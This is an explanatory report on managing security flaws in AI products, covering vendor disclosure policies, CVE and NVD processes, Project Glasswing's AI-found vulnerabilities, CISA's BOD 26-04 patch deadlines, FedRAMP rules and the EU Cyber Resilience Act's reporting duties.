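A flaw can enter any of these databases only after someone reports it, and many AI companies offer no way to do that. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies from 264 AI vendors on the vendors' websites and the main bug bounty platforms. They drew the vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address or something similar. Among companies that provide models, 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms.

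Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded particular kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
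| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors clearly prefer flaws that break a familiar security rule. Their reasons for excluding other flaws resemble the assumptions behind ordinary vulnerability management. Meta excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded problems it could not fix directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible.

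Most vendors with a policy accepted reports without saying whether AI flaws were eligible. Piao and colleagues classed these vendors, 115 of the 264, as "silent". The policies date from 2025 or earlier, and vendors were revising them quickly, so some will have changed. Before it buys a product, the insurer can ask whether the vendor accepts reports of prompt injection and how soon it replies.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it on a different form for each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, but only two forms included that question. The study found little evidence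 that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI, their proposed remedy, is an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even holding the evidence can be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The form then suggests recipients based on the model named, and the reporter can choose among them or download the report and send it privately.

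Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the form's design, and asked security researchers to try early versions on real flaws they had found. The testers had trouble with ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers corrected. There is no evidence yet on whether the form leads to more reports or quicker fixes. The form also does not produce reports in the formats that regulators require.

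### What the NVD stopped doing

A flaw may have an identifier but lack the details that make the identifier useful, because CNAs can publish fairly bare records. The NVD used to fill in the rest, a process called enrichment. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) ended its policy of enriching every CVE. Its staff had enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were still accelerating.

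NIST now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. The NVD still lists all other CVEs, but labels them "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. NIST also moved its pre-March 2026 backlog of unenriched CVEs into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular CVE, and NIST will do so as resources allow.

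NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. Under this policy, the public might never have learned that NIST's analysts scored EchoLeak lower than Microsoft did. A single score is simpler to use, but often only those who made the product or found the flaw have checked it. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told a CVE Program forum in July 2026 that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a score outright. Models may do better when they assess each CVSS metric in turn.

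### How a scanner misses an AI library

Many scanners find flaws by matching names. The scanner lists the software on a machine, converts each name into a standard product identifier called a CPE, and looks for CVE records that contain the same identifier and list the installed version as affected. If nobody has added a CPE to the record, the search returns nothing, and the administrator sees the same result as for a library with no known flaws.

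A missing score can hide a flaw even when the scanner has matched it. Many security teams set their tools to raise an alert only above a certain severity score, such as 7.0. Depending on the tool, a flaw with no score may trigger no alert or appear at the bottom of the list.

Even when the NVD did supply version data, it could mislead scanners, as it did for Ray and Langflow. The records that CNAs write also vary, as two prompt injection records from November 2026 show:

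| Product and flaw | Data in the record | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasonix, CVE-2026-123653 | The CNA supplied a CPE, the affected versions, the fixed version and severity scores | A scanner can find the flaw without help from the NVD |
| REMS, CVE-2026-126767 | The CNA supplied the product name, versions and scores but no CPE | A scanner that needs a CPE finds nothing until someone adds one |

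Both records come from CIRCL. REMS is a commercial monitoring product with a chat assistant. Its flaw became public on 20 September but had no CVE record until 11 November, so even a perfect scanner relying on CVE data would have missed it for 52 days.

Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended at the July forum that organisations use package URLs, or PURLs, which identify software by the site that distributes it and its name there. Langflow's is `pkg:pypi/langflow`. PURLs suit AI libraries well because most come from public package sites. The insurer could choose a scanner that also reads OSV and GitHub's advisory database, which list flaws by package name. It should also set the scanner to flag unscored vulnerabilities for a person to assess. For a library that matters to its business, it can email NIST.

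### More CVEs, and what they mean

The number of CVEs has grown faster than experts expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives a total of 48,171 for 2025. In February 2026 FIRST forecast about 50,000 for the year, and the researcher Jerry Gamblin later predicted 70,135. By mid-November the 2026 count had passed 100,000, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

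The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Gamblin argued there against talk of an apocalypse. He said that CVE is a naming system and that it is growing partly because more organisations now report flaws, including ones that would once have gone unrecorded. Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence said that the number of disclosed flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Ray Carney of the scanner maker Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists but not which flaw an organisation should fix first.

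They are right that a count of CVEs is a poor measure of risk, but VulnCheck's steady 1.4% still implies more exploited flaws as the total grows. It gives about 670 for 2025's total and 1,400 for a total of 100,000. If the share has really held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. That conflicts with Hansen's account, although the two may measure exploitation differently, and attackers may not yet have exploited many recent flaws.

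More reports also mean more work, whatever the risk. Participants in the forum's survey described backlogs, burnout and tenfold increases in reports, many of them duplicates or well-written accounts of flaws that did not exist. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run. It probably overstates the strain on the average organisation, because about half the respondents worked in receiving and checking reports. Some respondents also said AI had sped up their analysis and drafting.

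Chris Nims of the bank Capital One suggested arguing less about priorities, since engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. AI now writes many such fixes, and Nims said about 80% of them needed no changes from human reviewers. This approach works best for code an organisation can edit and release itself. The insurer cannot edit or release fixes for a claims assistant it bought, so it still needs to rank flaws. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, another scanner maker, warned that attackers can combine flaws that look minor separately, and the insurer's ranking should account for this.

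### Letting AI companies assign identifiers

CISA has called for AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE Program. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out how leading AI companies could assign identifiers to flaws they discover. Their models may find flaws faster than existing procedures can handle them. The pilot will last six months, after which the program will decide whether to continue, change or end it.

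A participating company must have a person validate each finding and provide evidence that others can reproduce. It may not assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, it contacts the supplier, which can choose any CNA. If no CNA has assigned an identifier and published the record after 72 hours, the company may do so. Three days is very little time for a volunteer maintainer. However, the pilot also requires a coordinated disclosure process for flaws of medium or high severity, and companies are told to minimise the time users are exposed without a fix.

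Some of the requirements would help deployers directly. Companies should propose a fix or mitigation where they can, unless the maintainer does not want one, and should assess how likely real installations are to be exposed. The program also recommends that they attempt an SSVC analysis, which CNAs do not commonly provide.

The pilot largely preserves who decides whether a flaw in an AI product gets a CVE identifier, because a supplier that is a CNA still has the first right to decide for its own products. Under the pilot, companies should also not assign an identifier to a flaw that is reachable only in a kind of installation the supplier does not support. This rule should keep out many theoretical findings, but it could also have excluded Ray's missing login, which attackers exploited on clusters that Anyscale had expected users to keep behind a firewall.

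## Project Glasswing and the US three-day patch rule

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large technology firms early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The programme, called Project Glasswing, found flaws much faster than people could check and fix them. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which expects AI to further shorten the time defenders have to respond, ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days but let them leave many others until the next upgrade.

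### Who got the model

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners for Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The firms were to use the model for defensive work on their own products and open-source software.

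Anthropic did not release the model to the general public because attackers could have used the same abilities. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

### Flaws found, reported and fixed

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot follow most of this work, because companies often repair their own products quietly.

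The open-source part is easier to follow. Anthropic scans public code itself, reports flaws to the maintainers and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves some of the May figures, and the November ones come from Anthropic (2026):

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
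| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458. The growth in unpatched flaws was probably a little larger, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

Most of the 37,966 possible flaws have not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers will probably not fix, so it overstates how many of the findings are useful.

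To work around the shortage of reviewers, Anthropic has sent some findings straight to maintainers, often at their request. These make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, and some will be false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has published results for 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six had low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

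VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer fixes, 217, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to two counts. Anthropic marks 217 entries as "fixed" in its public ledger, while its dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied. The dashboard's figure of 629 is the better measure of repairs.

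VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic is shifting the work of checking onto maintainers is better supported. Cornelißen also repeats VulnCheck's comparison, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, against 51.3% for the maintainers. A deployer that receives an AI-written report should therefore reassess the severity before it reschedules other work.

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies own the code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

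### Measuring the effect on the firms

Mosk's November 2026 study covers the partners' own products. Disclosures rose at many companies in 2026, so the raw numbers are not enough to judge the model's effect. Mosk therefore compared 13 firms that had access to the model with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it, because Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese-controlled companies. The data run from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

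The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much more disclosures grew in one group than in the other. Mosk estimated this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for constant differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than a small router maker. The month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it received the model, and 0 otherwise.

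The estimate of β is 0.784, which means disclosures rose to about 2.2 times (e^0.784) what they would otherwise have been, or about 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not just trivial bugs. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if the launch caused the increase.

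Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and disclose under stricter national rules. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China instead, the estimated increase fell to about 40% (β = 0.339). That comparison ends in May 2026, before some of the 26 may have gained access, so it leaves out the months of greatest growth. Even so, some of the doubling may come from differences between Chinese and other firms.

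Mosk found no sign that fixing had slowed. Flaws that outside researchers reported through one large disclosure programme took no longer to fix than before, and Linux distributions still passed on fixes in a median of one day. But these figures cover only flaws that vendors have fixed and disclosed. The partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in a month, while the study implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. Thousands of undisclosed flaws may have been waiting for repair, and outsiders could not have counted them.

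The results on attacks are encouraging but limited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so attackers do not seem to have used the extra disclosures. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the patches.

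### Fixes that nobody installs

Customers were falling behind on patching before Glasswing began. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials on figures from Verizon's 2026 data breach report. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fully fix one rose to 43 days. The catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to use, so the rate for other flaws is unlikely to be better.

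Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites a July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders. In the survey, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing their software supply chains was that they detect more vulnerabilities than they can fix. Only 11% planned to put their next spending into more detection.

### From one list to four questions

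In 2021, CISA created the KEV catalogue and issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01. Federal civilian agencies must follow such directives by law, but they faced no penalty for missing the 2021 directive's deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies normally had 14 days to fix a recent flaw after it was listed and six months to fix an older one, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). CISA could set other deadlines, and allowed 21 days for Langflow's 2025 flaw. The deadline for a flaw was the same whether the affected machine was a public web server or a computer in a locked laboratory.

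On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that directive, and a 2019 one on internet-facing systems, with BOD 26-04. CISA (2026) gave attackers' use of AI as one reason, because it may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The new rule is based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and the combination of answers determines the action.

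*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC security centre, sets out the four questions in BOD 26-04.

- **KEV status:** is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Public exposure:** can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet, wherever it physically is?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate the first four steps of an attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
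- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the software, or see all the information on the system? Anything less counts as partial.

The last two questions come directly from SSVC. Together the answers give 16 combinations:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
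| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

The table does not use CVSS scores. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. A flaw that gives an attacker total control can wait until then, provided that it is not in the KEV catalogue, that strangers cannot reach the machine and that attackers cannot automate the attack.

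The table allows 14 days to fix a KEV flaw that gives total control if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. Some accounts of the rule are wrong. Tenable, for example, writes that every KEV flaw giving total control must be fixed within three days, with forensic triage. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* gives the same 16 deadlines as CERT/CC and adds that they run in calendar days, so weekends count.

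According to chrisnaish (2026), in *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04*, the patching period starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when a federal monitoring dashboard shows it on one of the agency's machines, whichever comes first. Disconnecting a machine from the internet can lengthen the deadline, and a new KEV listing can shorten it overnight.

Agencies had to revise their policies at once and their procedures within 60 days. From 7 December 2026, they must meet the deadlines in the table. They must also keep a continuous record of every machine that outsiders can reach, because exposure is the one factor CISA cannot assess for them.

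In *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA promises to publish answers to the other three questions for every CVE identifier. According to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, the answers on automation and technical impact existed for only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing data, but the gap still affects deadlines. If an exposed flaw gives an attacker total control and is not in the KEV catalogue, the answer on automation determines whether the deadline is 14 days or three.

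### Checking for a break-in

For three of the 16 combinations, agencies must also carry out forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether someone broke in before the patch arrived. A patch does not remove an intruder or make stolen passwords safe again.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the timetable that CISA recommends, counted from the KEV listing:

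| Hours after listing | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether triage applies, call in the response team, and set up communications that do not depend on the affected systems |
| 2–24 | Copy the contents of memory and other evidence that would vanish when the machine is switched off, then install the patch |
| 6–24 | Begin to contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
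| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps |

The order of steps matters most on the first day. Installing a patch often means restarting the program, which can erase attack traces that exist only in memory. An AI server needs particular care because it often holds keys to other services.

### Three AI cases in the table

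Suppose the new rule had already been in force when CISA listed the Langflow flaw on 25 March 2026, and an agency had a Langflow AI application server exposed to the internet. The flaw let a stranger run any code without an account, so it would almost certainly have counted as "automatable" and as giving "total control". The agency would have had until 28 March to fix the flaw and check for a break-in, but Langflow's maintainers did not release the corrected version until 14 April, 17 days after the deadline.

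Taking the server off the internet would have been sensible but would not have changed the deadline, because the table sets three days with triage for a KEV flaw that is automatable and gives total control, whether or not the machine is exposed. The agency would probably have had to remove Langflow or ask CISA for help. Even before the KEV listing, the deadline in the table would have been only three days from when the flaw appeared on the agency's dashboard.

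Suppose an agency runs an open model on a server that only its own staff can reach, and someone discloses a flaw that gives an attacker total control of the server. If the attack is hard to automate, the fix can wait for the next upgrade. If it is easy to automate, the agency has 60 days. A KEV listing would shorten these deadlines to 14 days and to three days with triage, respectively. Staff who plan to fix the server in the second month therefore need to be able to do it within three days if the flaw is listed.

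The exposure question suits AI servers less well than web servers. It is about whether a stranger can connect to the machine, but an attack on an AI system can arrive inside a file. An attacker could exploit the PyTorch flaws without contacting the server, because a member of staff could download a harmful model and open it. Under a literal reading of the rule, that server is not exposed. A cautious deployer would count any machine that opens files from outsiders as exposed.

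The third case is a prompt injection with no CVE identifier, such as a new wording that makes an agency's assistant reveal parts of other people's files. An agency can't use the table here, because CISA uses CVE identifiers both to list flaws in the KEV catalogue and to publish its answers on automation and impact. A scanner also has nothing to show on the dashboard.

An agency could still answer the questions itself. The assistant is exposed if strangers can send it email. The impact is probably partial, since SSVC uses "partial" for limited access to information and for attacks with only a small chance of total control. An attacker can send thousands of emails automatically, but it is debatable whether an attack that works only some of the time is "reliably" automatable. The table gives 14 or 60 days, depending on that answer. Neither deadline makes much sense for a weakness that no patch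 removes. The agency could cut the assistant's permissions within 14 days but would still have to keep the record open.

Flaws in ordinary software can also fall outside the rule. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them. Both exclusions applied to Langflow's March flaw during its first week.

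### Whether agencies can do it

CISA tried the table on the vulnerabilities at one large agency. Only 1% fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued that deferring those fixes would free staff to patch the urgent flaws faster.

This trial measured how much work would be urgent, not whether the agency could finish it in time. At an agency with 100,000 open vulnerabilities, 1% is still 1,000 urgent fixes. The share will vary between agencies, because one with many public websites has more exposed machines than one whose systems are mostly internal.

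Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Organisations in general take a median of 43 days to fix a KEV flaw completely, so they would have to work about 14 times faster to meet a three-day deadline. They may have been slow partly because they treated every KEV flaw alike, as Butera's argument implies, but there is no evidence yet on how quickly agencies move when most of the other work can wait. CISA allowed only two days for the Langflow flaw it listed in August.

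The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, and Wiley Rein warns that others may mistake it for a schedule everyone should follow. The insurer with the claims assistant can borrow the table and set its own deadlines. It might allow itself a week where agencies have three days, provided it can disconnect an affected server on the first day. It would benefit most from the deferrals, which would give its staff a written reason to leave some flaws unpatched.

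### How the rule reaches cloud suppliers

Agencies run much of their software, including AI services, on other companies' computers. The directive does not bind those companies directly, though it instructs agencies to review their contracts with them. On 16 June, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, announced that its new vulnerability rules for those services would become compulsory on 7 December 2026, the day the agencies' deadlines begin. It had planned to introduce them in June 2027.

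A supplier that is not ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and every agency will be told. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules. FedRAMP considers monthly scans insufficient, though most certified services have relied on them.

FedRAMP's rules are stricter than the directive in one respect. Suppliers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. The shorter deadline therefore applies by default to flaws that CISA has not yet analysed.

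The rules are also more flexible. A supplier need not fully fix a flaw once it has mitigated it so that attackers can no longer automate an attack on it or reach it from the internet. This suits AI services better than a patch deadline does. A supplier could respond to a prompt injection by blocking outside links in its assistant's answers, as Amazon did. Suppliers must still fix KEV flaws by the directive's deadlines unless they have a valid technical reason not to. FedRAMP also has suppliers judge how exploitable a flaw is, so its rules could in principle cover flaws with no CVE identifier, but its notice does not address prompt injection.

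Customers outside government may also benefit if a supplier uses the same procedures for everyone. The insurer could ask its provider whether the service it buys is the certified one and whether it can see the reports that agencies receive.

### Shorter deadlines elsewhere, and the risk of haste

Garrity told CyberScoop that the directive joins similar guidance from India and the UK. India's deadline is 12 hours. The UK has advised organisations to prepare for a wave of patches, and its Cyber Essentials scheme allows 14 days for critical updates.

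A 12-hour deadline would have required organisations to patch Langflow's March flaw about eight hours before the first recorded attack, if a fix had been available. CISA's timetable allows up to 24 hours to save evidence and install the patch, so an organisation with a 12-hour deadline would have to collect the evidence in half the time or risk losing it.

The main objection to such deadlines is that rushed fixes break systems. Turning on Ray's login, for example, cuts off any machine without the right token. Haste can also lead people to install the wrong release, as it did with Langflow 1.8.2 and the harmful LiteLLM releases.

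These cases justify a short test more than a long delay. CISA normally expects agencies to install the patch but tells them to contact it if doing so would cause severe difficulty. An organisation without that option can disconnect the exposed server or cut the server's permissions within hours, then use the rest of the three days to confirm that the patch is genuine and works on a copy of the system. The insurer would therefore need to decide in advance who may switch off the claims assistant on a Saturday and how staff will handle claims without it.

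## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited flaws within 24 hours

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds the companies that sell software, unlike CISA's directive, which binds the agencies that use it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, whether or not they have a fix. From 11 December 2027 they must also release products without known exploitable flaws and keep fixing flaws found later, usually for at least five years. A deployer has no duties under the Act unless it also sells a product, but it can expect more from suppliers the Act covers.

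### Which AI products the Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU.

The Act applies to software that the user receives and runs. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance with 67 worked examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance is not binding, but national authorities will probably follow it. According to the Commission, as quoted in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026), software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not covered on that basis alone. An AI assistant that people use only through a browser is therefore normally outside the Act. If its provider is a medium-sized or large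 company, another EU cybersecurity law, the NIS 2 Directive, applies to the service instead.

Many installed programs also depend on a server. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) counts the server's processing as part of the product if it happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. The processing still counts if the function is not the product's main one or if the server is rented from a cloud company.

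For the insurer's claims assistant and similar products, these rules suggest the following answers:

| Product or service | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant that the insurer installs on its own computers | Yes | The insurer receives the software and runs it |
| The software firm's own server, which the installed assistant needs to look up policies | Yes, as part of the assistant | It meets all three conditions |
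| An AI laboratory's hosted model, which the assistant calls | Probably not as part of the assistant | The laboratory developed it independently, but the firm must still assess the risk of relying on it |
| Claims assistant used only through a browser | Normally no | The insurer only gets access to it |
| Assistant that the insurer builds for its own staff | No | Nobody places it on the market |

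The Act can cover an AI service for one customer but not for another. Where a customer has installed Outlook and the Office programs, the servers behind Microsoft 365 Copilot are probably part of a covered product, because Microsoft makes both. They probably aren't for a customer who uses Copilot only in a browser, although a flaw like EchoLeak could affect either customer.

Accounts of the guidance disagree about whether the servers that deliver updates are part of the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists them among the manufacturer's internal systems, which are excluded, while SCHUTZWERK includes an update service that the manufacturer runs. A firm that sends new model weights to its customers should include its update server in its risk assessment, since an attacker who controlled it could replace every customer's model.

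### When a company that uses an open model becomes the manufacturer

A company that markets a product under its own name is the product's manufacturer, even if it had someone else develop it. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* notes that this applies even to products given away free. A software firm that builds an open model into its claims assistant and sells the assistant is therefore its manufacturer. According to Orrick, the firm does not have to make an open-source component comply with the Act separately. But the assistant as a whole must comply, and the firm must handle vulnerabilities in every component.

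The model's developer often has fewer duties or none. Free and open-source software comes under the manufacturer's rules only if its publisher makes money from it, for example by charging for it, using it to sell other services, or requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Selling support separately is not enough. Hosting software, as Hugging Face and PyPI do, does not by itself make a site the software's supplier. Organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties.

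It is unclear how well the open-source rules fit models, because the Act defines open-source software by its publicly shared source code, and a file of weights is not source code in the usual sense. This could matter a great deal to a laboratory that publishes weights, but it matters less to the software firm, which has to deal with flaws in the model either way and may be the only company in the chain with a legal duty to do so.

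If the insurer fine-tunes an open model for its own claims handlers, it does not become a manufacturer, because it does not put the result on the market.

### What manufacturers must report

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting the products' security. A vulnerability is a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. For severe incidents, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the example of one that compromises availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality. If attackers broke into the software firm and added code to the assistant's updates, that would probably be a severe incident, even if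 the assistant itself had no flaw.

For both kinds of event, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

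The deadlines depend on when a manufacturer "becomes aware". The Commission says this happens once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its own product. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, added in September that a published exploit is not enough if nobody has seen attackers use it. Manufacturers need not report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

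The reporting duty covers products already on the market before 11 December 2027, while most of the Act applies only to products placed on the market from that date or substantially modified after it. If reporting had followed the same rule, manufacturers would have had almost nothing to report for the first 15 months, while attackers went on exploiting products already in use. The duty also continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, so a firm may have to report an attack on an old assistant that it no longer has to repair.

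Manufacturers submit reports through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, a website that opened on the day the reporting duty began. The manufacturer selects the national incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where it mainly makes decisions about its products' security. According to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), this will often be where its engineers work rather than where it has its head office. That CSIRT and ENISA normally receive the report at the same time, and the CSIRT then forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a report sent to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, in which case the manufacturer would have to resubmit it.

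National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A flaw in a library inside the assistant

Suppose the software firm sells its claims assistant as a program that insurers install. The firm has its headquarters in Ireland, but it would report to the Dutch CSIRT because its engineers, who decide on the product's security, work in the Netherlands. The assistant uses an open-source library to read PDFs, and in November 2026 someone discovers that a crafted PDF can make the library run an attacker's code.

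| Date in November 2026 | What happens | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5th, 09:00 | A CVE record for the library appears, with reports of attacks on other products | Assess its own product without delay; no deadline is running yet |
| Friday 6th, 15:00 | An insurer's logs show a successful attack on the assistant, and the firm's engineers confirm it | Start counting the hours |
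| Saturday 7th, 15:00 | | Have sent the early warning, naming the EU countries where the assistant is available |
| Sunday 8th | The firm works out that switching off PDF import blocks the attack | Tell its customers |
| Monday 9th, 15:00 | | Have sent the 72-hour notification |
| Thursday 12th | The firm releases a version with a repaired library | |
| Sunday 22nd | | Have sent the final report, counting from the mitigation |

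According to SCHUTZWERK, the firm has to ask whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether attackers are exploiting it there. The CVE record therefore does not start the 24-hour reporting period on Thursday. If the assistant included the library but never called the faulty function, the firm would have nothing to report under Article 14.

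In ENISA's factsheet, the 14-day period for the final report starts with a corrective measure such as a patch, which would make the report due on 26 November. In other accounts, including Help Net Security's, a mitigating measure can also start the period, which would make the report due earlier. Meeting the earlier deadline is safer, and the firm could already describe the patch by then.

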